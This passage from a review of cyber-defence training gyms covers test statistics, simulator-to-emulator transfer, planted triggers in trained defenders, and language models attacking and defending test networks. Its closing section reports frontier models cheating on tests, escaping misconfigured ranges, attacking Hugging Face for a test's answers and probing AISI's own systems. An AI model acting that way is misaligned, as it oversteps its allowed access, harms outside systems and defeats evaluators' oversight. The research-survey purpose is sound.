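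*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes backdoors that an attacker plants in a component or adds after training, so a trustworthy training process is not enough either.

### What a clean test record proves

If a defender fails in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent episodes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger appears once in a million episodes and always causes a failure, a test of 100,000 episodes has a 9.5 per cent chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about three million episodes.

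The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a test without failures. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent after 1,000 episodes without a failure, and probably below one in a million after three million such episodes.

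Simulators make tests of that size possible. At the speeds given earlier, three million episodes of 100 steps would take about 11 days in CybORG and about 17 minutes in MiniCAGE, excluding the time the defender needs to choose its actions. Three million episodes would take 57 years on FARLAND's emulator, where an episode with ten machines averages ten minutes on a 16-processor system.

The limit holds only for the policy tested, so a retrained policy needs a new test. It also holds only for the mix of situations that the gym generates. Meijer's defender kept Meander from disrupting the operational server in all 1,000 episodes, so its failure rate against Meander is probably below 0.3 per cent. That limit does not cover the trained attacker, against which the same defender failed in 40.6 per cent of episodes.

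More generally, random testing estimates an average:

failure rate = Σ over s of P(s) × f(s)

Here P(s) is how often the gym produces situation s, and f(s) is how often the defender fails in it. As with average scores, P(s) is irrelevant when an opponent can choose the situation. Suppose a trigger always makes the defender fail but appears in only one in a million random episodes. It causes a failure rate of one in a million in the gym, but 100 per cent when an intruder uses it every time.

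Longer tests don't solve this. A CAGE 2 observation has 52 bits, so it has 2⁵², or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, possible values. Three million episodes of 100 steps contain at most 300 million of them, fewer than one in ten million. Many of the rest can never occur in the gym, but an attacker needs only one that can occur and that the defender handles badly.

### What a search adds

A search uses the result of each trial to decide what to try next. Suppose a defender fails only when 20 on/off features of the network all have particular values. A random trial has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of finding the failure. If each of those 20 values makes the defender do slightly worse, a search can test the features one at a time and find the combination in about 20 steps.

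Training an attacker is a search of this kind, and it works when partial success earns some reward. This helps explain why the behaviour tree, which rewards progress through the network, led to much stronger attackers than the gym's own rewards. A failure found by a search certainly exists, at least in the gym, but a search that finds none gives no limit like 3/n, because its trials are not a random sample and the next method may succeed.

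The best protection against false reassurance is to search for attackers in many different ways. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in general, found that the attacker settings that worked best against one defence often failed against another. It also found that ranking agents by their average or median result can place one with catastrophic failures above one without any. It recommends reporting the worst result, or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers. If a defender loses 20 points against each of 19 attackers and 500 against a twentieth, its median loss is 20 and its mean loss is 44, but its average loss against the worst 5 per cent of attackers is 500.

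Planted triggers are the hardest for a search to find. If getting 19 of a trigger's 20 features right has no effect on the defender's behaviour, the trials give no sign of progress and the search does no better than guessing. Someone who plants a backdoor has good reason to design it this way. The defender's neurons may still respond to part of the trigger even when its behaviour doesn't change, and that response could guide a search, but Vyas and colleagues tested their detector only on complete triggers.

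## Do results from a gym hold on a real network?

All the scores so far come from simulated or emulated networks. A defender may do worse on a real network than in the gym, a loss called the sim-to-real gap. Researchers have measured part of the gap by training agents in a simulator and then running them in an emulator. The clearest results are encouraging, but they come from attacking agents on networks of about ten machines.

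### Two sources of the gap

Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between a gym and a real network into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the real network, with its users and attackers, and the gym's copy of them. The modelling gap arises when designers turn that copy into a learning problem. They have to decide how long a step lasts, what the defender observes, what it can do and what earns a reward. Training on a company's live network would remove the virtualisation gap, but designers would still have to make those decisions.

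The table gives an example of what can go wrong with each component.

| Component | Choice in the gym | Effect on a real network |
|---|---|---|
| Virtualisation: hosts | an exploit works whenever the vulnerable service is running | patches stop some exploits, so the defender guards the wrong machines |
| Virtualisation: users | nobody is working | the defender cuts off legitimate traffic |
| Virtualisation: attackers | the attacker always takes the same route | the defender neglects the other routes |
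| Modelling: time | Restore takes no time | the server is down for minutes while the intruder moves elsewhere |
| Modelling: observations | a flag shows whether a host is compromised | no monitoring tool supplies that flag, so the policy lacks an input it relies on |
| Modelling: actions | one "block" command covers all of a host's services | the defender can't stop an attack on one service without cutting off the others |
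| Modelling: rewards | restoring a laptop and restoring a vital server carry the same penalty | the defender takes the server offline as readily as the laptop |

An emulator runs real software, but it can still misrepresent what a defender would see. Its designers can copy a "compromised" flag from its internal records as easily as they could from a simulator's, which gives the agent information a human operator wouldn't have. Hicks and colleagues also warn against giving the agent less information than a human operator would have.

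Dividing training into episodes is another modelling choice, since a real network never resets and an intruder may wait months or years before attacking. Short episodes favour actions that bring benefits soon, which is why restoring User1 in the earlier fifteen-step example would have been worthwhile only in a longer episode.

### Fitting a simulator to real software

Designers can narrow the virtualisation gap by deriving a simulator from recorded events instead of writing its rules by hand. In CyGIL's emulator, the attacker runs real attack tools on virtual machines. A program then generates a simulator from the emulator's logs. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, describe the process:

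1. An agent acts in the emulator. The program records each action, with the observations before and after it.
2. The program counts how often each action led to each result.
3. The simulator reproduces those results with the same frequencies.
4. An agent trains in the simulator.
5. The agent goes back to the emulator for a test. If it falls short, it trains there for a while, and the program uses the new records to build a better simulator.

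The rule in steps 2 and 3 is

P(o′ | o, a) = N(o, a, o′) / N(o, a)

Here N(o, a) is the number of times the agent took action a after observation o, and N(o, a, o′) is how many of those times observation o′ followed. Suppose the agent tried a remote login 40 times after the same observation and gained a new host 28 times. The simulator lets that login succeed with a probability of 0.7. With 40 attempts, the true probability could plausibly be from 0.56 to 0.84. If the log contained two attempts and both worked, the simulator would treat the login as certain to succeed, and an agent could learn to rely on it. The test in step 5 can expose such errors.

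When a combination of observation and action never occurs in the log, as is true of many, the simulator returns the result that seems most likely. For an attacker's action, that result is usually no change, because most untried commands lack something they need to run. Li and colleagues note that the same guess would often be wrong for a defender.

### CyGIL's results

The test network had nine hosts in four subnets. The attacker started on a computer it had taken over through phishing and had to reach the server that manages every account on the network. The attacker could use 16 techniques, which become several hundred variants once the details of each command are filled in.

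Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, report that training in the emulator took 9 days with DQN and 12 days with PPO. Training in a simulator fitted to 157,000 logged steps took 17 minutes with DQN and 26 minutes with PPO. When tested in the emulator, the agents trained in the simulator followed the best attack path in more than 50 episodes.

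These times don't include the time needed to collect the log. In the *Unified Emulation-Simulation* experiments, ten days of random actions did not produce a good enough simulator, but the log of a complete training session did. By then the emulator had already been used to train an agent, so the simulator saved time only on later agents. Li and colleagues therefore alternated between the emulator and the simulator.

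| Stage | Environment | Time | Average return in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | emulator | 35.5 hours | −0.9 |
| 2 | simulator | 29 minutes | 26.5 |
| 3 | emulator | 1.1 hours | 26.5 |
| 4 | improved simulator | 4 minutes | 92 |

The highest possible return was 92. The four stages took about 37 hours, compared with 7 to 20 days in the emulator alone. The final agent found the best path in all 50 test runs, so its failure rate on this network is probably below about 6 per cent, by the 3/n rule from the last section.

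The method can train a very good attacker from a mediocre attacker's log because the simulator can join pieces of different episodes. If the attacker got from A to B in one episode and from B to C in another, an agent in the simulator can practise going from A to C, even though no logged episode did so.

Scores in the simulator can also be too low. The 157,000-step log included virtual machine crashes and resets, which agents encountered more often in simulated tests than in the emulator. Li and colleagues advise against judging a policy by its simulator score alone.

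CyGIL's observations also help a policy transfer. *CyGIL* (Li, Fayad and Taylor, 2021) explains that the attacker sees whether it has found a password or a new address, but not the actual password or address. The program fills in those values when it sends the command, so a host can change its address without disrupting the policy. But all of CyGIL's transfer tests used the network that had produced the log, so they don't show how an agent would do on a different network.

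### NASimEmu

NASimEmu combines a simulator, whose rules were written by hand, with an emulator built to check whether those rules are realistic. Each exploit in the simulator corresponds to a module of Metasploit, a widely used toolkit of ready-made attacks. The emulator converts the agent's choice into a Metasploit command and turns the resulting log into an observation in the simulator's format.

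*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) trained an attacker on two kinds of small simulated network, then ran it on a network of ten virtual machines, including the router and the attacker's own machine. The attacker broke into a web server, discovered four more hosts and took control of one that held nothing valuable. It then moved to a host with a database, gained root access and recovered the secret file. The whole attack took 17 steps.

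Unlike in the simulator, connections sometimes failed, and so did some exploits, for no obvious reason. The attacker recovered by trying again, because a failed action leaves its observation unchanged and the policy then usually picks the same action. Retrying is a good response to a temporary fault but would be useless against a patched service. The attacker had little reason to learn when to give up in the simulator, because an exploit there always works if the matching service is running.

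Janisch and colleagues conclude that the simulator is realistic, but they report the transfer as a single qualitative run. By the formula in the last section, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. It is also unclear how new the network was to the attacker. The main text describes it as a kind used in training, but the appendix names a different kind, although the command printed there matches the main text. The run does show that the two environments are compatible, which is an achievement for a gym of this type.

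### How Cyberwheel uses detection tools

CyGIL and NASimEmu mainly address what the attacker can do, while Cyberwheel addresses what the defender can observe. Hicks and colleagues cite Cyberwheel as an example of good practice. When the attacker acts, a modelled detector may or may not raise an alert. The gym builds the defender's observation from these alerts, which are also what a real security team would work from, and never gives the defender the true state of a host.

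In principle, the designers could replace the modelled detector with the real tool without changing the policy's inputs. The policy would still perform worse if the real tool's error rates were very different from the modelled ones.

Cyberwheel also has an emulator. Du and Kiekintveld (2026) note in *FOE-Dreamer* that it runs virtual machines with known vulnerabilities but lacks realistic simulated users. They train a defender in their own emulated network. A dash in the table means that neither they nor Hicks and colleagues give a result.

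| Gym | Origin of the simulator's rules | Agent moved to the emulator | Emulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyGIL | counts from the emulator's logs | attacker | 9 hosts | best path in all 50 runs |
| NASimEmu | written by hand to match Metasploit | attacker | 10 virtual machines | reached its target in one run |
| Cyberwheel | written by hand, with modelled detectors | – | – | – |

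Published experiments in Cyberwheel's simulator can also be small. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* uses five hosts in its experiment.

Some second-hand evidence comes from CybORG's abandoned emulator. According to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, the developers used it to confirm that actions, observations and changes of state matched the simulator. But Du and Kiekintveld cite a success rate of only 66 per cent for policies that the developers moved from the simulator to the emulator. Both reports could be right, because small differences add up over a run. If each step had a 98.6 per cent chance of matching the simulator, all 30 steps of a run would match only about 66 per cent of the time. Outside researchers can't check this without access to the emulator.

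All these tests measure only part of the total loss:

simulator score − real score = (simulator score − emulator score) + (emulator score − real score)

CyGIL and NASimEmu provide evidence about the first bracket. The second bracket could be larger, because an emulator's users and attackers are still programs.

### Why defenders are harder to move

An attacker's success in an emulator is weak evidence that a defender would succeed. The attacker mostly observes the output of its own commands, which a simulator can reproduce fairly well. The attacker also needs only one working route and can often retry after a failure. The defender's observations depend on detectors, users and an opponent, and it may lose by missing a single intrusion.

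CyGIL's counting method would also need changes before it could train defenders. Suppose an intruder is hiding on the network in half of the steps where the defender sees no alerts, and a hidden intruder has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a server in the next step. Across the log, a step without alerts then leads to a break-in 10 per cent of the time. If the defender restores the right host and removes the intruder, the observation is still "no alerts", so a simulator fitted to single observations still gives a 10 per cent chance of a break-in. An agent trained there would learn that restoring the host achieves nothing. The designers could fix this by adding past alerts and actions to the observation, but the number of combinations to count would grow quickly.

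Du and Kiekintveld describe CSLE, a platform by Hammar and Stadler that pairs a simulator with an emulator for defenders. CSLE measures statistics in the emulator, uses them in the simulator to learn responses to intrusions, and then tests those responses in the emulator.

Dstl, the British defence laboratory, went a step further and used physical equipment. Its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) supported four environments of increasing realism:

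- **Yawning Titan** is the abstract simulator from earlier sections.
- **PrimAITE** is a more detailed simulator. Its designers can specify which machines need to exchange information and give each machine its own pattern of normal and hostile activity.
- **Imaginary Yak** is a closed-source emulator that runs on containers and virtual machines.
- **PalisAIDE** is the most realistic of the four and combines virtual machines with hardware.

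One aim was to train a defender in PrimAITE and move it to PalisAIDE. Hicks and colleagues summarise the outcome from a paper that J. Short presented at a NATO symposium in 2025. The transfer had some success, but dealing with differences between the simulator and the real system took significant engineering effort. Their summary gives no score, network size or cost, so it shows that a defender can be transferred but not how much performance it loses.

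### A small change in the traffic

A trained system can fail even when it stays in the same emulator. Hürten and colleagues trained a neural network on one recording of traffic from the Thales gym, introduced earlier for its simulated users, and tested it on that recording and three others. The F1 scores cover five classes: harmless traffic and four stages of an attack.

| Test recording | Share of connections that are attacks | F1 score |
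|---|---|---|
| same version as in training | 9.2% | 0.88 |
| more realistic delays between actions | 1.5% | 0.82 |
| five hours of activity instead of three | 9.3% | 0.83 |
| many failed address lookups by browsers | 1.1% | 0.27 |

The most likely cause of the fall to 0.27 is that the original network had seen too few failed lookups in training. The rarity of attacks can't explain it, because attacks were almost as rare in the recording with realistic delays. The traffic with failed lookups wasn't especially hard to classify either, since a network trained on the recording that contained it scored at least 0.74 on that recording. Adding failed lookups to the training data would probably help, but a designer can only add kinds of traffic that somebody has thought of.

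An F1 score of 0.27 doesn't show whether the detector mostly missed attacks or mostly raised false alarms. The score also falls when the detector confuses one stage of an attack with another. Even on its own recording, the detector labelled 28 per cent of clean-up traffic as staging, the stage when the attacker gathers data to steal. A defender that acted on this mistake might try to prevent a theft that had already happened.

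The same experiment shows that more realistic training data is not always better. The detector trained on the recording with many attacks missed almost none of the attacks in the recording with realistic delays, while one trained on the realistic delays missed 1.5 per cent of them. The extra examples of attacks seem to have helped more than a realistic proportion of attacks did.

Hürten and colleagues tested a detector, which only labels traffic. Their gym has a live data feed meant for agents that learn to defend the network, but they leave those agents to future work. A defending agent could do better than the detector if it had other sources of information, or worse if it isolated machines in response to false alarms.

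### Training without a simulator

A defender could avoid a simulator's problems by learning directly on a network that runs real software, but training would be slow. At five seconds a step, the four million steps that Le and Stadler used to train one CAGE 2 defender would take 231 days. Du and Kiekintveld try to reduce the number of steps with FOE-Dreamer, which learns a model of the network while defending it.

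Their test network has eight hosts in three subnets, including two public web servers, a database server and three user workstations. An intruder can break into a web server, guess a weak password on another machine and eventually steal the database. The defender receives new data every five seconds. It can isolate a host, reboot it, monitor it more closely, plant a decoy or do nothing. Training repeats four stages:

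1. **Collect.** The defender plays one episode of 100 steps on each of eight copies of the network.
2. **Fit.** A neural network, called the world model, learns to predict observations and rewards from the records.
3. **Imagine.** The defender plays further episodes inside the world model, without touching the real machines.
4. **Optimise.** The program improves the policy on those imagined episodes.

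The world model does the same job as CyGIL's generated simulator, but it keeps a memory of earlier steps, so it can in principle represent an intruder who is hiding. It also separates the effects of the defender's actions from changes caused by users. Another component estimates what kind of attacker is present by learning to predict the attacker's next action and target.

Three days of training allowed fewer than 400,000 steps on the eight copies, a tenth of Le and Stadler's total. The table shows average scores over five training runs. The cautious attacker abandons a host when it suspects a decoy, while the bold attacker carries on if the target looks valuable. Rainbow and IQN are standard algorithms without a world model.

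| Defender | Cautious attacker | Bold attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| World model without the two additions | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow | −102 | −76 |
| IQN | −118 | −84 |
| Hand-written rules | −138 | −88 |
| Random actions | −152 | −242 |
| No action | −178 | −285 |

The comparison with Rainbow is not quite even, because FOE-Dreamer's training also used a record of the attacker's actual moves, which it needed in order to learn to predict them. The plain world model had no such record and still beat Rainbow, though by less. Against the cautious attacker, their averages differ by 24 points, with standard deviations of 16 and 20.

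On real software, isolating a host took less than a second and rebooting one took two to six seconds, so the defender also learned to prefer isolation when the two were otherwise equally good. It could not have learned this in CAGE 2, where each action takes one step.

Du and Kiekintveld test on an "operational network", which they define as an emulated network with scripted users and attackers. Their method would be hard to use on a company's live network. The reward depends on whether the attacker has compromised a host, which the defender can't observe and nobody would know for certain during a real intrusion. The program also restores all eight machines from saved copies between episodes, which takes 35 to 90 seconds. A company can't reset its only network every nine minutes, and that network should not be under attack in every episode, as the emulated one is.

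While the defender was unsure which attacker it faced, it also sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting machines, which disrupted users for no benefit. Du and Kiekintveld did not test it against other types of attacker or on another network, so the results don't show that it would cope with either.

### Is any trained defender in operational use?

Lohn and colleagues knew of no system in operational use in June 2023, and none of the later studies discussed here documents a trained defender on a live network. In the most recent studies, from 2026, Du and Kiekintveld leave the move to a production network to future work, and Hürten and colleagues still plan to compare their emulated traffic with real traffic. PalisAIDE includes real hardware, but it is a test environment.

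Li and colleagues suggest that early agents might assist human security teams. Before letting a trained defender act, a company could feed it live alerts and record what it would have done. That would show whether the alerts resemble those in training and how often the defender would have interrupted healthy machines. But an intruder would never have to respond to the defender's actions, so the trial would not show whether the defender can stop one.

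## What changes when language models attack or defend?

The agents described so far started with no knowledge of networks and learned one gym by trial and error. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has already learned a good deal about computer security from its training text, so it can attack or defend in a gym without practising there. But it is much slower and costs more per decision. In 2025, language models defended far worse than trained agents in CAGE 4. A 2026 study in another gym found the reverse. As attackers, the strongest models now take over test networks that run real software, although those networks had no defenders.

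### Connecting a language model to a gym

A gym sends out numbers and expects a number back, so a language model needs an adapter that translates in both directions. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, built one for CAGE 4. It works as follows at each step:

1. The adapter turns the observation into text. The text gives the mission phase, the defender's last action and its result, messages from the other defenders and a list of suspicious events.
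2. It sends this text to the model with a fixed set of instructions (the prompt), which explains the task, the actions and the format of the reply.
3. The model replies with an action, a target and a reason.
4. The adapter finds the matching action in the gym's list. If it can't read the reply, the defender sleeps for that step.

Small choices in the adapter affect how well the model defends. When the prompt did not define Remove, the model treated it as disconnecting a host. Castro and colleagues sent the model only the current observation, to save money. As Rice and colleagues point out, CAGE 4 reports an event only in the step when it happens. An alert that the model does not act on immediately is therefore missing from its next prompt.

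An experiment of two 500-step episodes took 45 seconds with five trained defenders and 4,705 seconds with five language-model defenders using the fastest model. The language-model defenders took about 0.9 seconds per decision. At that speed, the four million steps that Le and Stadler used to train one defender would take 44 days.

### Language-model defenders in CAGE 4

Castro and colleagues compared a team of five language-model defenders with a team of five trained defenders. For the trained team, they retrained versions of KEEP, the graph-based entry, to exchange messages. Each team faced the standard attacker and four variants of it, including a stealthy one and one that focuses on disruption. The trained team averaged −493, and the language-model team, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, averaged −2,547. Each experiment had only two episodes, but the gap is about four times the larger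 standard deviation, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

In mixed teams, one language model defended the headquarters network and four trained agents defended the rest. OpenAI's o3-mini did best in that role but was the slowest of the four models tested. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest score.

The models gave plausible reasons for most of their actions, but they misread which defender had sent a message and sometimes changed the meaning of an action. The o3-mini defender kept laying decoys and analysing hosts, and avoided Restore. Castro and colleagues suspect that their prompt caused this, because it warned that Restore disrupts users. The prompt also left out Sleep, so the model had to give an order at every step, even when an earlier action was still running and the simulator would discard the new order.

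Some of the gap therefore comes from the set-up. The trained agents had practised on the scoring rule, but the language models' prompt never mentioned a game or a reward, because Castro and colleagues wanted to see how a model would handle a realistic incident. The style of the prompt may also have lowered the language models' scores. In preliminary tests with a single language-model defender, GPT-4o-mini scored −2,888 with plain instructions and −3,810 with the main experiment's prompt style, which added examples and told the model to act as a security expert.

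Against the attacker that concentrates on disruption, the language-model team scored worse than no defence. Castro and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which penalises lost service but not an intruder's control of a host. A factory owner who cares mainly about keeping services running might still prefer the undefended network against this attacker.

### A 2026 result that points the other way

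In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) split the defender into a planner and an executor. Every five steps, the planner chooses a subnet to protect. At every step, the executor isolates a host in that subnet, places a decoy or does nothing. Either part can be a PPO policy or a language model used without further training. They tested the combinations in Cyberwheel on networks of three sizes, retraining the PPO policies for each size but leaving the language models unchanged. The table shows the percentage of steps in which the attacker disrupted a server.

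| Planner | Executor | 15 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | PPO | 1.22 | 5.10 | 15.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | PPO | 16.45 | 3.20 | 9.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Trendyol-70B (security model) | Trendyol-70B | 0.05 | 2.80 | 11.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 4.45 | 5.75 | 14.10 |

A sufficiently capable language model acting as both attacker and defender did far better than the trained pair. Neither size nor extra training on security text guaranteed this, since the Trendyol model is large and has had that training but still failed on the largest network.

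Replacing only the planner achieved much less. On the largest network, three different language models paired with the PPO executor produced identical results on all three of the study's measures. The most likely explanation is that the executor behaved the same way regardless of the planner's instructions.

This result shows that untrained language models can defend at least as well as trained agents. It also offers a way to avoid retraining, because one model handled networks that differed 67-fold in size. The adapter could use every reply, so unreadable replies were no longer a problem.

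Better models are only part of the explanation. Llama-3.3-70B came out in December 2024, slightly before o3-mini, and Cyberwheel gave it an easier task than CAGE 4 gave the models tested there. Llama had three kinds of action and faced one scripted attacker that always follows the same sequence of stages. Its observations included past alerts and an estimate of how far the attack had progressed. Rerunning the CAGE 4 experiment with that kind of memory and a stronger model would separate the two explanations.

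The comparison has other weaknesses. Each language-model result comes from 20 episodes with one random seed, so even if no episode had any disruption, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent of episodes. The PPO pair may also have been poorly trained for the larger networks. Most importantly, the three measures count only what happened to the attacker's moves, so a defender that cut off half the company could score very well on all three. The reward penalises isolating a healthy host, but Doppalapudi and colleagues don't report how often the defenders did so.

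### Language models as attackers in gyms

A language model can also play the attacker. *COHORT* (2026) reports that language models with no special training matched or beat purpose-trained agents as attackers in NetSecGame, another gym. In *No One Architecture Fits All*, Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that which kind of attacker does better depends on the network. They ran trained attackers and language-model attackers against trained defenders for 200 episodes per combination. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the attacker disrupted at least one host.

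| Attacker | CAGE 4 | Cyberwheel, 100 hosts | Cyberwheel, 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained attacker | 78.5 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 18.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| gpt-oss | 2.0 | 33.5 | 19.5 |
| DeepHat | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The attackers failed at different stages. On the largest network, the trained attackers gained root access in at most 3.5 per cent of episodes, while Foundation-Sec, a small model specialised in security, did so in 91 per cent. In CAGE 4, gpt-oss gained root access in every episode but caused disruption in only 2 per cent.

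These differences are useful to a tester because a defender that faces only the trained attacker on the largest network gets almost no practice against an intruder with root access, and one that faces only gpt-oss in CAGE 4 gets almost no practice in stopping the final step. However, Shaikh and colleagues did not include a scripted attacker, so their results don't show whether a language model is a harder test for these defenders than a script. Inside a gym, a language model picks from the same list of actions as a script, so it can change the order and the targets but can't use a technique the designers left out.

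This variety is expensive. The language models used 102,000 to 217,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) per CAGE 4 episode, and the two models that used the most tokens had the least success. On the Cyberwheel networks, Foundation-Sec used 29,000 to 51,000 per episode. At that rate, the 40,000 episodes in Le and Stadler's training run would use about one to two billion tokens. Testing a trained defender over 200 episodes is affordable, but training one against a language model that chooses every move is not yet practical for most researchers.

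Experiments with language models are also harder to repeat. A scripted attacker with a fixed random seed makes the same choices in the same situations. Castro and colleagues set their models to vary their replies, and a model that a company offers online can change or disappear between studies.

Researchers have found several ways to call the model less often:

- In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation*, a language model sets the attacker's strategy every 20 steps and a trained policy chooses the individual moves.
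- *Ask the Expert* (2026) trains a PPO defender for CAGE 2 and consults a language model once in every ten batches of 2,048 steps.
- *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* uses a language model only before training, for example to adjust the settings of a scripted attacker so that it behaves more aggressively.
- In Trident, which an earlier section introduced, the model writes the attacker's whole program before the episode starts.

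The last approach solves most of the repeatability problem, because the finished program is a script that anyone can save and run again at full speed. Masukawa and colleagues trained a small model to plan such attacks by rewarding it for plans that worked in the gym. The model worsened the scores of four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 183 per cent before this training, counting only programs that ran, and by 628 per cent after it, counting failed programs too. GPT-4o managed 49 per cent without the training, but Masukawa and colleagues had developed their prompts around the small model, and GPT-4o was two years old by then. The comparison is therefore little guide to what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

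### What frontier models do in test networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the strongest models in cyber ranges, which are networks of virtual machines running real software. The model types commands, reads the output and has to find each weakness itself, rather than choosing from a menu of actions. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Completing it requires a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

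| Report | Range | Model | Full completions | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | none |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | none |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | every completed run | automatic protection on each machine; nobody responding |

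The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the May results and describes both ranges as small and undefended. The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which no model had done before. In July, AISI still described its ranges as lacking active defenders.

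Zero Energy is harder. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, and its builders tried to secure it and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the two models got in by doing their own security research, which involved forming hypotheses, testing them and building tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives Astra's time as just over five hours, which may refer to a single fast run.

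AISI cautions that it had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network also had no real users and no security team. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that Zero Energy may be better secured than many real companies.

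Attempts are also cheap, so an attacker can afford to fail often. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one attempt of 100 million tokens in AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model that anyone can download.

### What this means for defenders trained on scripts

None of these studies puts a frontier model against a trained defender on a network of real software. The gym experiments have active defenders but use weaker language models and a fixed list of attacks, while the ranges test the strongest models without an active defender. Any claim about how a defender trained against scripted attackers would fare against GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore an inference.

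Defenders trained in these gyms may do poorly against language-model attackers. Wrecker, the modified CAGE 4 attacker, used only familiar actions and still made two leading defenders lose about six times as much. A model that invents techniques can also produce evidence for which the defender has no input. Language-model attacks also last much longer than the episodes in which defenders train. If a defender acted every five seconds, as in Du and Kiekintveld's emulated network, a 15.4-hour attack would last about 11,000 steps, compared with 500 in a CAGE 4 episode.

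The slow pace of these attacks could help the defender. A trained policy chooses an action in about a millisecond, and an intruder who spends hours on failed experiments may set off many alerts. The ranges can't show whether these advantages would be enough, because the models had no reason to avoid detection.

Until such a test exists, and given the costs above, researchers could train defenders against many fast attackers, including programs written by language models, and save the expensive models for testing. A few hundred episodes against a model that the defender never faced in training would tell researchers more than another thousand against the standard script.

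### Keeping the attacker inside the test

A simulated attack can't harm another computer, but an attack that works on the real software in an emulator may also work elsewhere. Only the isolation around the test network keeps the attacker away from real systems. A scripted attacker usually stops when its script no longer fits the situation, whereas a capable language model may look for another way to reach its goal, including one its designers never considered.

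In 2026, models from several laboratories got out of misconfigured cyber tests and reached real systems. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* mentions one case, in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face to get the solution to a test. It also reports that all five models in an AISI study broke the rules of their tests in 8 to 14 per cent of runs, without being prompted to. One of them, working on a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, went outside the test and set off an alarm by trying to get into AISI's own systems. AISI says the attempt might have succeeded against weaker security.

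Poor isolation can also distort test results. As far as AISI reports, nothing escaped through the faulty router in Zero Energy, but the router let the models skip part of the attack. Their success is therefore weaker evidence about the defences they bypassed.

People who build emulated gyms can use the same models to look for such mistakes first. Over two weeks, AISI had several frontier models search a test copy of its research platform for configuration errors. The models found several real errors, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.
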